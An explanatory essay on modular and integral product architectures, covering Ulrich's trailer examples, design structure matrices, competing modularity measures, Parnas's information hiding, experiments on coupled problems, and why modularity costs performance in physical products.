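# Modular and integral product architectures, and what modularity costs in performance

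## What makes a product modular or integral, and how is the difference measured?

Product architecture is the scheme that assigns a product's functions to its parts and specifies how those parts interact. In a modular architecture, each part performs one function and connects to other parts through a simple, fixed interface, so an engineer can redesign or swap one part without changing the rest. In an integral architecture, the parts share functions, or fit together so closely that engineers have to design them together. Most products lie between these extremes, with a desktop computer with plug-in cards near the modular end and a racing motorcycle's engine near the integral end.

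Design researchers usually consider modular products easier to understand, check and change, and think integral products perform better where weight, size, speed or energy use is at its limit. If both claims hold, insisting on modularity means giving up some performance. This trade-off now matters for AI as well as manufacturing, because AI systems produce circuits, structures and programs, and requiring these designs to be modular might help people inspect them. How much performance would be lost depends first on what counts as modular, which engineers have found harder to define than the everyday sense of the word suggests.

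### Functions, parts and interfaces

The usual starting point is a definition of product architecture by Karl Ulrich, then at MIT's business school. In *The Role of Product Architecture in the Manufacturing Firm*, Ulrich (1992) splits an architecture into three elements: the arrangement of the product's functions, the mapping from those functions to physical parts, and the specification of the interfaces between interacting parts.

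A function here is something the product does, described without saying which part does it. Ulrich's example is a cargo trailer with six functions: connect to the vehicle, protect the cargo from weather, minimise air drag, support the cargo's weight, suspend the trailer's structure, and transfer loads to the road. He draws each function as a box and joins the boxes with lines for the forces, materials, energy or signals that pass between them. The list of functions depends on the level of detail. At the coarsest level the trailer has a single function, "expand cargo capacity", which an airship could perform just as well as something on wheels.

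Ulrich illustrates the mapping from functions to parts with two trailers that do the same six things. In the first, each function has its own part: a box protects the cargo, a hitch connects to the vehicle, a fairing cuts the drag, a bed carries the load, springs suspend the structure and wheels pass the load to the road. The second also has six parts: the upper and lower halves of a body, a nose piece, straps that the cargo hangs from, covers for the spring slots, and the wheels. The nose piece helps connect the trailer to the vehicle, cut the drag and carry the load, and the two body halves also carry part of the load. So some parts serve several functions, and some functions depend on several parts. Design theorists use the term "function sharing" for the use of one part for several functions.

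An interface is the agreed boundary across which two parts exchange force, material, energy or signals. The parts need not touch. A remote control and a television, for example, communicate through an infrared link. The specification for the interface between the first trailer's box and its bed covers the dimensions of the contact surfaces, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint must bear.

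That joint is also Ulrich's example of coupling, in which changing one part forces a change in another. Suppose the box grips the edge of the bed in a slot whose height matches the bed's thickness. If the engineers thicken the bed to carry heavier cargo, the slot no longer fits and they have to redesign the box too. In the de-coupled version, nothing on the box depends on the bed's thickness. Ulrich admits that almost any two touching parts are coupled to some extent, since raising the operating temperature of one by 1,000°C would force a redesign of nearly any neighbour. He therefore counts a dependence as coupling only if it matters for changes someone would usefully make.

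On this definition, a modular architecture needs both a one-to-one mapping between functions and parts and de-coupled interfaces. An architecture that lacks either is integral. A trailer with one part per function is still integral if its box has to change whenever its bed does, even though people may call it modular because it comes in separate pieces.

Ulrich tests whether a mapping is modular by imagining the product completely disassembled and asking whether the parts could be grouped into subassemblies that match the functions one to one. If they can, the mapping is modular. The test groups parts because every function relies on some screws and washers, so a one-to-one mapping between functions and individual parts seems impossible.

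Modular products also differ in how their interfaces are organised. In a slot architecture each part has its own kind of interface, so a car radio and a speedometer both attach to the instrument panel but cannot be swapped. In a bus architecture all the parts plug into one common element through the same kind of interface, like expansion cards in a personal computer or lamps on track lighting. In a sectional architecture the parts join directly to each other, with no common element, through identical interfaces, like lengths of pipe or the pieces of a sectional sofa. Ulrich presents these as idealised types and expects most real products to mix them.

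### Near-decomposability and the independence axiom

When Ulrich wrote, several theorists already equated uncoupled design with good design. *A Network Approach to Define Modularity of Components in Complex Products* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2007) traces the idea to the architect Christopher Alexander and to Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. Alexander described designing as dividing a problem into minimally coupled groups. Simon used the term "nearly decomposable" for systems whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

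Simon illustrated near decomposability with a building that has well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Heat evens out quickly among the cubicles in a room but slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, an observer can study each room as if the others did not exist. The building is only nearly decomposable because the slow heat flow between rooms adds up. Over a day, the rooms affect each other, though only through their average temperatures.

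The engineer Nam Suh turned the preference for uncoupled design into a rule. His independence axiom, the first principle of his method of axiomatic design, requires that a designer be able to satisfy each functional requirement without disturbing the others. Designers can check this with a table that lists the requirements down the side and the design parameters (the things the designer can set) along the top, with a mark wherever a parameter affects a requirement. If only the diagonal has marks, each parameter affects one requirement and the design is uncoupled. *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005; this is Eun Suk Suh, not Nam Suh) includes such a table for a conventional airliner. The wing provides lift, the tube holds the passengers and the tail gives control, so only the diagonal is marked. In an aircraft whose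 wing and body blend into one shape, the single body does all three.

Suh's axiom and Ulrich's modularity overlap but differ, although Hölttä and colleagues treat them as roughly equivalent. A washbasin with separate hot and cold taps has coupled controls, because turning either tap changes both the flow and the temperature. A mixer with one lever, lifted for flow and turned for temperature, satisfies the axiom. But the lever is one part serving two functions, which makes the design less modular in Ulrich's terms. Suh recommended combining functions in one physical part wherever each could still be set independently.

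Suh made uncoupled design an axiom, but Ulrich replied that no single architecture is best in all cases and that the choice depends on what the maker wants from the product.

### Reading a design structure matrix

Engineers usually find out which kind of architecture an existing product has by drawing up a design structure matrix, or DSM. This is a square table that lists the product's parts in the same order down the side and along the top, with a mark wherever one part depends on another. Donald Steward introduced the method, and early users applied it to the tasks of a development project as well as to parts. Browning (2001), in *Applying the Design Structure Matrix to System Decomposition and Integration Problems*, therefore distinguishes static tables, such as a table of parts, from time-based ones.

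*Development of Measures to Assess Product Modularity and Reconfigurability* (Stryker, 2010) gives an example table with ten elements. The row for element 3 has marks under elements 1, 5, 6, 9 and 10, which element 3 depends on. The column for element 3 has marks beside elements 8 and 9, which depend on it. Some authors swap rows and columns, so the convention is worth checking first. A table that records only whether two parts connect does not show the direction of dependence, so it is symmetric about its diagonal.

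The parts can be listed in any order, and much of the method's usefulness comes from reordering them. If an analyst can arrange the list so that the marks gather into square blocks along the diagonal, with few marks elsewhere, the product is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense and each block is a candidate module. A part that connects to almost everything has a nearly full row and column in any order.

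In 2003 Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles published a much-cited study of a large commercial jet engine made by Pratt & Whitney, where Rowles worked. They divided the engine into eight systems and the systems into 54 components, then recorded five types of design dependency between components: spatial, structural, material, energy and information. They called a system modular if its interfaces were mostly with a few physically adjacent systems, and integrative if they spanned all or most of the engine.

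Six of the eight systems were modular. These were the fan, the low-pressure and high-pressure compressors, the burner and diffuser, and the high-pressure and low-pressure turbines. They sit one behind another along the path of the air, and each interacts mostly with the systems next to it. The two integrative systems were the mechanical components, including the main shafts and bearings, and the externals and controls, meaning the pipework, wiring and control equipment that serve the engine along its whole length. The study therefore did not classify the engine as a whole as modular or integral. It also used "modular" more loosely than Ulrich, basing the term on where a system's links go and not on how many functions each part performs.

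A table of dependences between pairs of parts does not easily capture requirements that belong to the whole product. Sosa and colleagues discussed two remedies in 2007, when they returned to a large commercial aircraft engine. One is to record such a requirement as a dependence between the parts it affects. For example, if the clearance between two components influences the behaviour of the rotor, those components get a strong spatial link. The other is to add a "virtual" part to the list to represent the requirement. Both remedies require the analyst to use judgement before calculating any measure.

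### Three ways to put a number on modularity

*Integrative Complexity* (Sinha, Suh and de Weck, 2018) reports that the many proposed measures of modularity fall into two families. One counts the links between modules, and the other compares features such as materials, suppliers or manufacturing processes. Only coupling and the sharing of functions bear directly on performance, and Hölttä and colleagues used three measures of that kind.

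The simplest measure is the number of functions per part. It follows from Ulrich's one-to-one mapping, so a perfectly modular product scores one, and a product whose parts perform more than one function each scores higher. The ratio is easy to compute but crude. Because it is an average, it misses cases where several parts share several functions if the product has as many parts as functions. Ulrich's two trailers each have six functions and six parts, so both score one, though he devised them as opposite extremes.

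Guo and Gershenson proposed an index that starts from the DSM and needs the analyst to say which parts belong to which module. For each module, one takes the share of filled cells inside its own block, then subtracts the share of filled cells among those that link it to the rest of the product. The index is the average over all modules:

Index = average of [links inside ÷ (module size)²] − average of [links to outside ÷ (module size × number of parts outside)]

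A high score means dense modules with little between them, which is close to a direct translation of near-decomposability.

The singular value modularity index, or SMI, was Hölttä and colleagues' own proposal, and it needs no module boundaries. It rests on a standard result of linear algebra: any table of numbers is the sum of simple layers, each a single pattern multiplied by a weight. The weights, sorted from largest to smallest, are the table's singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on. If a few heavily connected parts dominate the product, a few large weights dominate the list and the rest drop away fast. If the connections spread evenly, the weights decline gradually. For a product with N parts the formula is:

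SMI = 1 − [σ₁(σ₁ − σ₂) + σ₂(σ₂ − σ₃) + … + σₙ₋₁(σₙ₋₁ − σₙ)] ÷ (N × σ₁), where n = N

Scores run between 0 and 1, and higher means more modular.

If a product has seven parts that all connect to one another, its DSM has a one in every cell off the diagonal. The singular values are 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The 6 is the weight of the pattern that weights all parts equally, because each part has six neighbours, and the 1s are the weights of the six remaining patterns. Only the drop from 6 to 1 contributes to the sum, which is 6 × (6 − 1) = 30. The divisor is 7 × 6 = 42, so the SMI is 1 − 30/42, or 0.29.

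If one part connects to the other six, which have no links among themselves, the pattern is a bus. Its singular values are 2.45, 2.45 and five zeros, and the SMI rises to 0.65. In a chain, where each part connects only to the next, the singular values decrease in small steps and the SMI is 0.82. Hölttä and colleagues call the chain "fully modular". The bus and the chain each have six connections, so the difference in SMI comes entirely from how the connections are distributed. *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products* (Hölttä-Otto and de Weck, 2007) reports the SMI alongside the non-zero fraction, which measures the amount of coupling as the share of DSM cells that are filled.

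*Metrics for Assessing Coupling Density and Modularity in Complex Products and Systems* applies the SMI to 15 real products and systems and finds scores from 0.05 to 0.95, nearly the whole scale.

### Why the measures disagree

The label "fully modular" is questionable for a chain, because a chain has no groups and Simon's idea is about groups. A small calculation with two eight-part products shows the difference. The first has two separate blocks of four parts, with every part connected to the other three in its block and to nothing else. Almost any engineer would call it modular. The second is a chain of eight parts, cut into two modules at the middle.

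| Pattern of eight parts | SMI | Guo–Gershenson index |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate blocks of four | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same two blocks, with one part assigned to the wrong module | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| A chain, cut in the middle | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The chain is more modular than the blocks by the SMI but much less modular by the Guo–Gershenson index. The results differ because the SMI measures the absence of dominant, highly connected parts, while the Guo–Gershenson index measures the extent to which parts form dense groups with few connections between them. A design can have one property without the other.

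The middle row shows a second problem. When the analyst puts a single part on the wrong side of the module boundary, the Guo–Gershenson index falls by half, although the product has not changed. Hölttä and colleagues noticed this sensitivity when they took real products apart. They found the choice of module boundaries subjective and offered the SMI partly to address this. Sinha and colleagues later proposed an alternative, integrative complexity, which is the complexity of the whole system minus the summed complexities of its modules. It also depends on where the analyst draws the module boundaries.

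The measures also disagree on real products. Of the two telephones and two computers Hölttä and colleagues measured, the mobile phone was the most integral by the SMI, but the laptop was the most integral by the other two measures. Within each pair of similar products, all three measures agreed on which was more integral, which suggests that comparing similar products is safer than ranking different kinds of product.

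The SMI doesn't require module boundaries, but it still depends on an analyst's judgement about what counts as a part. For a product in which every part connects to every other, the formula reduces to 2/N, where N is the number of parts. The score is 0.29 with seven parts, but falls to 0.10 if the analyst divides the same product into 20 parts, all still connected to each other. The score for a bus architecture rises from 0.65 with seven parts to 0.78 with 20. A finer parts list can therefore make one product look more integral and another more modular, with no change to the hardware.

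Chiriac, Hölttä-Otto and colleagues (2011), in *Level of Modularity at Different Levels of System Granularity*, measured the modularity of 88 idealised architectures and one real printing system, each described at two levels of detail. The printing system came out slightly integral at the coarse level and quite modular at the finer one. The direction of a change, towards more modular or more integral, could still be the same at both levels. Such measurements are therefore more reliable for telling whether a redesign increased a product's modularity than for telling how modular the product is.

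Even at a fixed level of detail, a product can reasonably be broken down in more than one way. In *Three Approaches to Complex System Decomposition* (2011), Chiriac, Hölttä-Otto and colleagues divided a Xerox office printer with thousands of physical parts in three ways: by the chunks that come off during disassembly, by its functions, and by the chapters of its service manual. Experts on the system approved all three.

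At the first level the tables had 38, 16 and 15 rows respectively, and at the second level 80, 27 and 45. The number of heavily connected elements that cut across the printer varied from two to five, depending on the method and the level. By eye, all six tables looked like a mixture of modular and integral. The study did not compute modularity scores for the three breakdowns, so it shows how much the input to a measure can vary but not how much the score would.

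No measure of modularity has become standard. According to Stryker, a review of the field by Gershenson and colleagues found some agreement on what modularity means but none on how to measure it, and some subjectivity in every method. In *Modularisation Metrics*, Lennartsson, Raudberget and colleagues (2022) still attribute part of the gap between research and industrial practice to shortcomings in measurement. A rule that set a threshold for modular designs, such as "SMI above 0.8", would be close to meaningless unless it also specified how to list the parts, because designers could otherwise meet the threshold by changing the list.

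The level also matters because one product can be modular at one level and integral at another. In most passenger cars the body is also the frame, an example of function sharing, but the radio performs one function and can be removed without changing the parts around it. Sosa and colleagues therefore also define modularity for single components, as the degree to which a component lacks connections to the others. They propose three versions, based on a component's direct links, its distance from the other components, and how often it forms a bridge between two others.

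When only direct links are counted, the central part of the seven-part bus scores zero because it connects to all six other parts. Each outer part lacks five of its six possible connections and scores 0.83. An engineer could replace any outer part easily, while a change to the central part could affect all the others. The product's overall SMI of 0.65 does not show this difference between the parts.

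## Does modularity help people understand, check and replace parts?

People who praise modular products usually say that each module can be understood, tested and replaced on its own. A product can offer one of these benefits without the others. Most people can replace a phone charger without knowing how it works, for example, and an engineer may understand a welded car body completely but have no practical way to replace one section of it.

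In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006), the economist Carliss Baldwin and the management scholar Kim Clark say that engineers modularise to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to leave room for an uncertain future. The first reason roughly corresponds to making parts easier to understand, and the third to making them easier to replace. Baldwin and Clark don't list easier testing, which has the weakest evidence of the three benefits this section covers.

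### Hiding decisions inside modules

By the early 1970s, programmers already divided large programs into modules, but the systems people cited as troublesome were often highly modular. Parnas (1972) argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that programmers were drawing the boundaries between modules in the wrong places.

His example was a small program that builds an index. It takes lines of text, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the shifts alphabetically. The line "fast red car" also produces "red car fast" and "car fast red", so someone can look it up under any of its words.

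Parnas thought most programmers would divide this program into the steps they would draw in a flowchart. One module reads the text, a second makes the shifts, a third alphabetises them, a fourth prints the result, and a fifth runs the others in order. The modules are small and their interfaces are well defined, but they all work directly on the same tables in memory, so each one depends on how those tables are laid out.

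Parnas's alternative starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult, or that are likely to change. Each decision goes to one module, which hides it from the rest. He called this criterion information hiding. In his second version of the program, only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word.

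Parnas then went through five changes that someone might plausibly want to make, and traced how far each would spread.

| Decision that changes | Flowchart modules affected | Information-hiding modules affected |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | All | One |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | One |
| Storing an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Three | One |
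| Alphabetising the whole list in advance | At least two | One |

Both versions have separate modules with specified interfaces, and both work. They could even be the same running program once assembled, because they differ in what programmers read and change. So the number of modules is a poor guide to whether a change will stay inside one of them.

The evidence on understanding is weaker than the evidence on change. In the flowchart version, a reader has to know something about three other modules to follow the printing module, because their methods determine what is in the tables. Parnas wrote that this was not true of the second version, but he called that his "subjective judgment" and did not test it on readers. The program is also so small that he estimated a good programmer could write it in a week or two, so the difficulties that make modules necessary would not arise.

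He also found a mistake in his own design. He had specified that the shift module would deliver the shifts in a particular order, although no other module needed that order. This ruled out a version that would produce the shifts already alphabetised and leave the alphabetiser with nothing to do. Even an expert working on a toy problem can design an interface that reveals too much, and may only notice afterwards.

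### Timing people on coupled problems

Two experiments tested more directly whether people struggle with coupling. In *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, Frey and Hirschi (2002) paid 12 people to solve problems on a computer screen. Each problem had two to five sliders and the same number of gauges, and participants had to move the sliders until every gauge was inside a target range that covered 5% of its scale. The gauges moved only when the participant pressed a refresh button, just as a designer learns the effect of a change only after running a test. Participants had no paper or calculator.

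Each slider moved one gauge in the uncoupled problems and every gauge in the coupled problems, often by similar amounts. In one coupled problem with three variables, moving the first slider by one unit shifted the gauges by 0.68, 0.66 and 0.32 units.

With two variables, coupling made only a modest difference, and people took an average of 40 seconds on coupled problems and 24 on uncoupled ones. Time on uncoupled problems rose linearly with the number of variables, but each extra variable in a coupled problem multiplied the time by about 3.4, so problems with five coupled variables took about 39 times as long as those with two. Frey and Hirschi had planned to go up to six variables, but many people in the pilot study became frustrated and would not finish.

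People also worked differently on the larger problems. When nothing was coupled, they set one slider, then the next. With two coupled variables, they usually moved each slider once to see what it did, then headed fairly directly for the target. With three or more, they took a less direct route, and in one typical solution almost half the moves took the gauges further from the target. Some people focused on two gauges and got those right while the others were far off, then had to start again with a different pair.

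Frey and Hirschi suggest that short-term memory explains the change. The psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind. Two coupled variables involve four numbers, one for each slider's effect on each gauge, but three involve nine and five involve 25. An uncoupled problem requires only one number at a time, however many variables it has.

A psychology experiment that did not involve engineering gives similar evidence. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), people had to interpret graphs in which several variables interacted, so they could not consider each variable separately. They became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

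Grogan and de Weck (2016), in *Collaboration and complexity*, repeated the slider task with 30 volunteers, recruited mainly from graduate engineering programmes at MIT, and added teamwork. The volunteers came in ten groups of three, and each session had 42 tasks, some for individuals and some for teams. The middle solution times, in seconds, were:

| Problem | One person | Two people | Three people |
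|---|---|---|---|
| 3 uncoupled variables | 14 | 32 | 33 |
| 6 uncoupled variables | 28 | not tested | 85 |
| 2 coupled variables | 14 | 31 | not tested |
| 3 coupled variables | 37 | 128 | 132 |
| 4 coupled variables | 106 | 341 | 653 |

One person dealt with six uncoupled variables faster than three coupled ones. After allowing for practice, team size and the width of the target, Grogan and de Weck estimated that each extra uncoupled variable multiplied the time by 1.31 and each extra coupled variable multiplied it by 2.85, a little below the earlier figure of 3.4. The new software updated the gauges without a refresh button, which may have helped.

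Even in the uncoupled team tasks, one person moved a slider while another saw the gauge it controlled. They could talk but could not see each other's screens. As a result, three people took 33 seconds to solve a problem that one person solved in 14. This delay comes from dividing the work across a link in the design, so it isn't evidence against giving each person a whole module. None of the tasks let a team split the problem into independent parts and work on them in parallel, which is where a modular design ought to help most.

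The experiments provide only limited evidence about real products. Their problems had two to six variables, one solution and no engineering context, whereas a real designer has experience, drawings and software. Real products are also usually coupled in some places and not in others. Frey and Hirschi themselves urge great care in applying the results. The direction of the effect seems reliable, since two teams found it with different participants and software, but the 185% figure is not suitable for estimating a development schedule.

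The participants' task also differed from that of someone reading a design. They tuned an unknown system until it met a target, but did not have to explain how it worked or find a flaw in it. "Uncoupled" here has Nam Suh's meaning, so a mixer tap with one lever would count, even though one part serves two functions. The experiments support keeping the effects of different settings apart, but provide much less evidence on whether each function needs its own part.

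Suh treated uncoupled design as an axiom, but Frey and Hirschi concluded that the need for it comes from the limits of human thinking and has exceptions. The number of steps a computer needs to solve the same coupled equations grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Going from two variables to five therefore takes a computer about 16 times as many steps, while it takes a person 39 times as long. In this kind of problem, coupling slows a reviewer with good software less than a reviewer without it.

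### Checking one module at a time

Modules that don't affect each other can be checked separately, which takes far fewer checks. Suppose a product has four modules, each with ten possible states. Checking each module separately takes 40 checks. If any combination of states might cause trouble, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, combinations to check. Even if trouble only arises between two modules at a time, the six possible pairs have 600 combinations.

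The saving holds only if the modules are independent, and testing them one at a time can't show that. Formal proof sometimes can, but most testers instead look at which parts depend on which. A design structure matrix records these dependencies.

Software researchers have turned the matrix into a measure called propagation cost. They start with a table of source files and mark each cell where one file calls on another. They then mark every indirect link, however long the chain, because if file A depends on B and B depends on C, a change to C might affect A. They also mark each file as reaching itself. Propagation cost is the share of cells that end up marked.

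In a chain of four files, A depends on B, B on C, and C on D. A can be affected by a change in any of the four files, B by a change in three, C in two and D in one, so ten of the 16 cells have a mark and the propagation cost is 62.5%. If a programmer removes the link between B and C, one of only three direct links, the chain splits into two pairs. The number of marked cells then falls from ten to six, and the propagation cost falls to 37.5%.

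*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) used measures like this one to compare the Linux operating system with the web browser Mozilla. Volunteers scattered across many organisations had developed Linux as open-source software, while Mozilla began as a company's proprietary product. The first version of Mozilla was significantly less modular than Linux. Its developers then reorganised the code to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux.

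The difference between Linux and the first Mozilla has at least two possible explanations. Open development might produce modular code because people who rarely meet can't coordinate on tightly coupled files, as MacCormack and colleagues suggest. But an operating system and a browser also do different jobs, and two products are too few to separate the two effects. The redesign of Mozilla is better evidence because it compares two versions of the same product. It shows that developers can make a tightly coupled program more modular after it is in use. Neither comparison measured how long testers took or how many faults they missed.

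Propagation cost is also easy to overinterpret, because it includes every file that a change could possibly affect. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* reports that a change to a randomly chosen file in Firefox, the browser that grew out of Mozilla, could directly affect ten other files on average and indirectly affect more than 2,300. The larger figure includes files connected only through long chains of dependencies, and most changes probably have no effect beyond the first step or two. The same analysis found no alarming problems with the browser's maintainability.

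Its figures over time are more useful to a tester. Individual files were becoming simpler and had fewer direct dependencies, but propagation cost, which measures how far a change can travel, stayed the same. A reviewer who looked only at single files would have seen steady improvement.

Whether coupling produces more defects is harder to establish. Sturtevant (2013), in *Technical Debt in Large Systems*, lists spreading changes, decaying designs and lost knowledge of the designers' intentions among the reasons large systems are hard to maintain. *Technical debt* is programmers' name for shortcuts that make later work more expensive. A longer study, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, scores each source file by its place in the network of dependencies and compares those scores with the costs of developing and maintaining software. It sorts files into four groups: peripheral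 files with few links, utility files that many others depend on, control files that depend on many others, and core files with many links in both directions.

Comparing groups of files in this way can show that coupling correlates with defects or productivity, but it can't show on its own that coupling is the cause. The core of a program may handle its hardest problems, which would produce bugs however programmers arranged the code. People may also edit and test core files more, and so find more of their faults. Less experienced programmers might do worse in any file they were assigned. A stronger test would reorganise part of a program and count the defects before and after, as the Mozilla comparison did for structure.

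### Replacing one part

The benefit for owners and manufacturers is easier to demonstrate, because someone can count parts. Ulrich did this with his two trailers, one with a part for each function and one whose parts share functions. He supposed that customers could choose whether to have low air drag and pick from two kinds of hitch, three levels of weather protection, three load ratings and three kinds of suspension, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 108, different trailers.

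The modular version uses one optional fairing, two hitches, three boxes, three beds, three sets of springs and one set of wheels. Ulrich puts the total at 12 types of part, though his list adds up to 13 if the wheels count.

The integral version needs 73 types of part, including the wheels. Its nose piece helps with the hitch, the drag and the load, so it has to come in 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 types. The upper and lower halves of the body come in 27 types each. The rest are three kinds of strap, three kinds of slot cover and one set of wheels. To carry heavier loads, the owner of the modular trailer buys a new bed, while the owner of the integral one needs a new nose and new body halves, which make up most of the trailer.

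The saving also depends on de-coupled interfaces. If the box grips the bed in a slot, each of the three boxes must come in three versions to fit the three bed thicknesses, and the total rises from 13 to 19 types. Ulrich's count assumes that customers can choose load rating and suspension independently, though he admits the two may be related on a real trailer.

Flexible manufacturing reduces modularity's advantage for the maker. If a factory needs an expensive tool for each type of part, 73 types are a serious burden. But Ulrich describes a factory where computer-controlled machines roll metal plates to any diameter, cut slots along any path, and switch quickly between shapes. Such a factory could make the integral trailer's parts as customers ordered them. The owner would still have to replace several parts to change one function, so the modular trailer would remain easier to repair and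 upgrade.

Replacement matters most where one part wears out or goes out of date sooner than its neighbours. This is why razor blades, vacuum cleaner bags and computer memory chips are separate parts. Modularity also lets makers change some parts between models and keep others. Sony kept the Walkman's tape mechanism through many models and changed the casing around it. Ulrich cites a 1986 study by Korson and Vaishnavi that found strong evidence that modular software is easier to change.

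### What it is worth to choose part by part

A maker who can replace one part can also keep the good results of a redesign and discard the bad ones. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, analyse this as a financial option, which is a right to do something without a duty to do it. An option is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, because its holder can ignore the bad outcomes. A maker who tries a new version of a module holds this kind of option, since they can keep the old version if the new one is worse.

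In the simplest form of the argument, a company redesigns a whole product. The new design's value follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average equal to the old design's value and a standard deviation of 100 points. Half the time the new design is worse, so the company keeps the old one and gains nothing. The other half of the time it is better, by about 80 points on average, so the expected gain is about 40 points.

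Now suppose the same product consists of four independent modules that contribute equally to its value. The standard deviation for the whole product is still 100 points, so the variance, which is its square, is 10,000. The variances of independent modules add up to the variance of the whole, so each module has a variance of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 50 points. Choosing the better of the old and new versions of one module is worth about 20 points. Across four modules that comes to about 80 points, twice what the company gained from accepting or rejecting the design as a whole.

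In general, with N modules and a standard deviation of σ for the whole product:

Expected gain = N × 0.40 × (σ ÷ √N) = 0.40 × σ × √N

So the gain grows with the square root of the number of modules. Four modules double it, and 16 quadruple it. The improvement comes purely from selection. A company that must accept or reject the whole redesign sometimes rejects an excellent engine because the new gearbox is bad.

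This result depends on four assumptions. The first is that the modules' results are independent. If they all turn out well together or badly together, choosing separately gains nothing and the figure falls back to 40 points. The second is that the product's value is the sum of its modules' values, which leaves out anything that depends on how they work in combination. The third is that the company can tell which version of each module is better. The fourth is that separate teams working within fixed interfaces produce new designs as good as those from one team designing everything, which is doubtful for some products.

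The model also includes no penalty for modularity. If the interfaces make the modular product start out 40 points worse than an integral one, they cancel the whole advantage of having four modules. As a rough rule, a modular architecture is worthwhile when the uncertainty about the results of redesigns is large compared with the performance lost to the interfaces. In a mature product, where engineers can predict the result of a redesign closely, σ is small and even a modest loss of performance may outweigh the value of the options.

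Modularity also requires more testing, because four modules give the company four new versions to test instead of one. If a test costs 10 points whether it covers a module or the whole product, the modular design is still ahead by 40 points to 30 after testing costs. If a test costs more than about 13 points, the company does better by testing and choosing whole products. Four tests are enough only if the interfaces are good enough for the tester to ignore the 16 possible combinations of old and new modules.

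Clark and Baldwin's fuller version allows for much of this. The value of experimenting on a module depends on how widely the results vary, what each experiment costs, and how "visible" the module is (how much of the rest of the product depends on it). Replacing a hidden module costs little, but replacing a highly visible one costs more because other parts have to change too. Clark and Baldwin add up the net value of the options over all the modules, then subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture.

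### What full decoupling adds

Separating a system into modules may add more complexity than designers expect. In *When Decomposition Increases Complexity*, Mukherjee, Hennig and colleagues (2021) followed a NASA field experiment in space robotics in which designers broke a system into modules so that different people could design them in parallel. The system's natural modules were only partly separable. When the designers decoupled them completely, the problem became more complex, sometimes substantially.

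Mukherjee and colleagues identify two ways in which this happened, and a longer account led by Taylan Topcu adds another. Ulrich's trailer can illustrate all three. First, decoupling creates interfaces. Once the box and the bed are separate, someone has to specify the joint between them. Second, functions have to be reallocated. A one-piece body both keeps out the rain and carries the load, but after the split someone has to decide which part does which, and what happens at the seam. The longer account also describes second-order effects, where one of these additions leads to further work. For example, bolts and flanges add weight, which might require stronger springs.

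This is a problem for the usual method of finding modules, in which an analyst rearranges a fixed list of parts until the marks in the matrix form blocks. Rearranging the list doesn't change the design, but removing the marks that remain outside the blocks takes engineering work and may add new rows to the matrix. An analyst who compares possible groupings before anyone has done that work will underestimate what the modular design requires.

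The NASA evidence comes from one project, so it cannot be used to estimate how often decoupling backfires. It also concerns the total information in the problem. The designer of a single module may still have had a simpler job than someone designing the whole robot, even though the jobs together had become more complicated. Parnas's program is the favourable case, in which a few well-chosen interfaces hid decisions that everyone would otherwise have had to take into account.

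### Clear modules and an unclear whole

Modularity's most dependable benefit is to owners, because it makes worn parts easier to replace. Whoever replaces a part needs to know only that the new one fits the interface and does the same job, and nobody involved has to understand the rest of the product. This fails when the interface specification omits a property that matters, as when a new part fits the bolt holes but runs hotter than the old one.

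Designers working on a module or its neighbors also benefit, because they can rely on the interface and ignore what is behind it. Ulrich cites evidence from Clark that the car makers with the shortest development times specified a component's function and interfaces but left its details open. This is also a correlation, since faster firms may differ from slower ones in many other ways, but it agrees with the slider experiments.

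Reviewers who have to judge the whole product gain the least from modularity, because some of what they need to know isn't in any single module. For example, every part of a vehicle adds mass, so no single part determines its acceleration. In the jet engine that Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles studied, the clearance between two components could influence the rotor's behaviour, and an inspector who approved each component separately could miss that effect. A reviewer can still save effort by checking the modules first, provided there is time left to check the interfaces and test the assembled product.

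Short tests of single modules can also mislead. In Herbert Simon's example of a building with insulated rooms, testing one room for a few minutes would not reveal the slow heat leakage that matters over a day.

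## Why does dividing a physical product into modules cost performance?

Because every part of a vehicle adds mass, designers who each work on one module can't easily make the whole vehicle as light as possible. Ulrich classes mass as global performance, along with size, drag, noise and vibration, because these depend on most or all of a product's parts. Local performance, like the brightness of a trailer's tail light, depends on one region of the product.

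Modular architecture tends to improve local performance, mainly for practical reasons. If the tail light is a module, the trailer maker can buy a standard lamp that a supplier has refined for years. If no standard lamp is good enough, engineers can design and test a new one without considering the rest of the trailer. A module can also have an integral design internally, as a tyre does.

Ulrich goes further and claims that only an integral architecture can optimise global performance. The claim is about the best achievable design, so a good modular product may still outperform a mediocre integral one.

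### How integral designs save mass and space

Designers often reduce mass and size by having one part do several jobs (function sharing) or by packing parts tightly around each other (geometric nesting). A conventional motorcycle has a steel frame separate from its engine and gearbox. Several high-performance motorcycles have no separate frame, because the aluminium casing of the engine and gearbox holds the machine together. The casing is already strong, so a frame would partly duplicate it.

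A car's wheel, for example, is nested among the suspension, brake and bodywork, which leave it barely enough room to move. This nesting also couples the parts. The shape of the wheel cover affects how well the brake cools, so a slight change to the cover can force engineers to redesign the brake disc.

Designers who must keep a product strictly modular can't use function sharing or nesting, because function sharing breaks the one-to-one mapping between functions and parts, and nesting couples the interfaces between parts.

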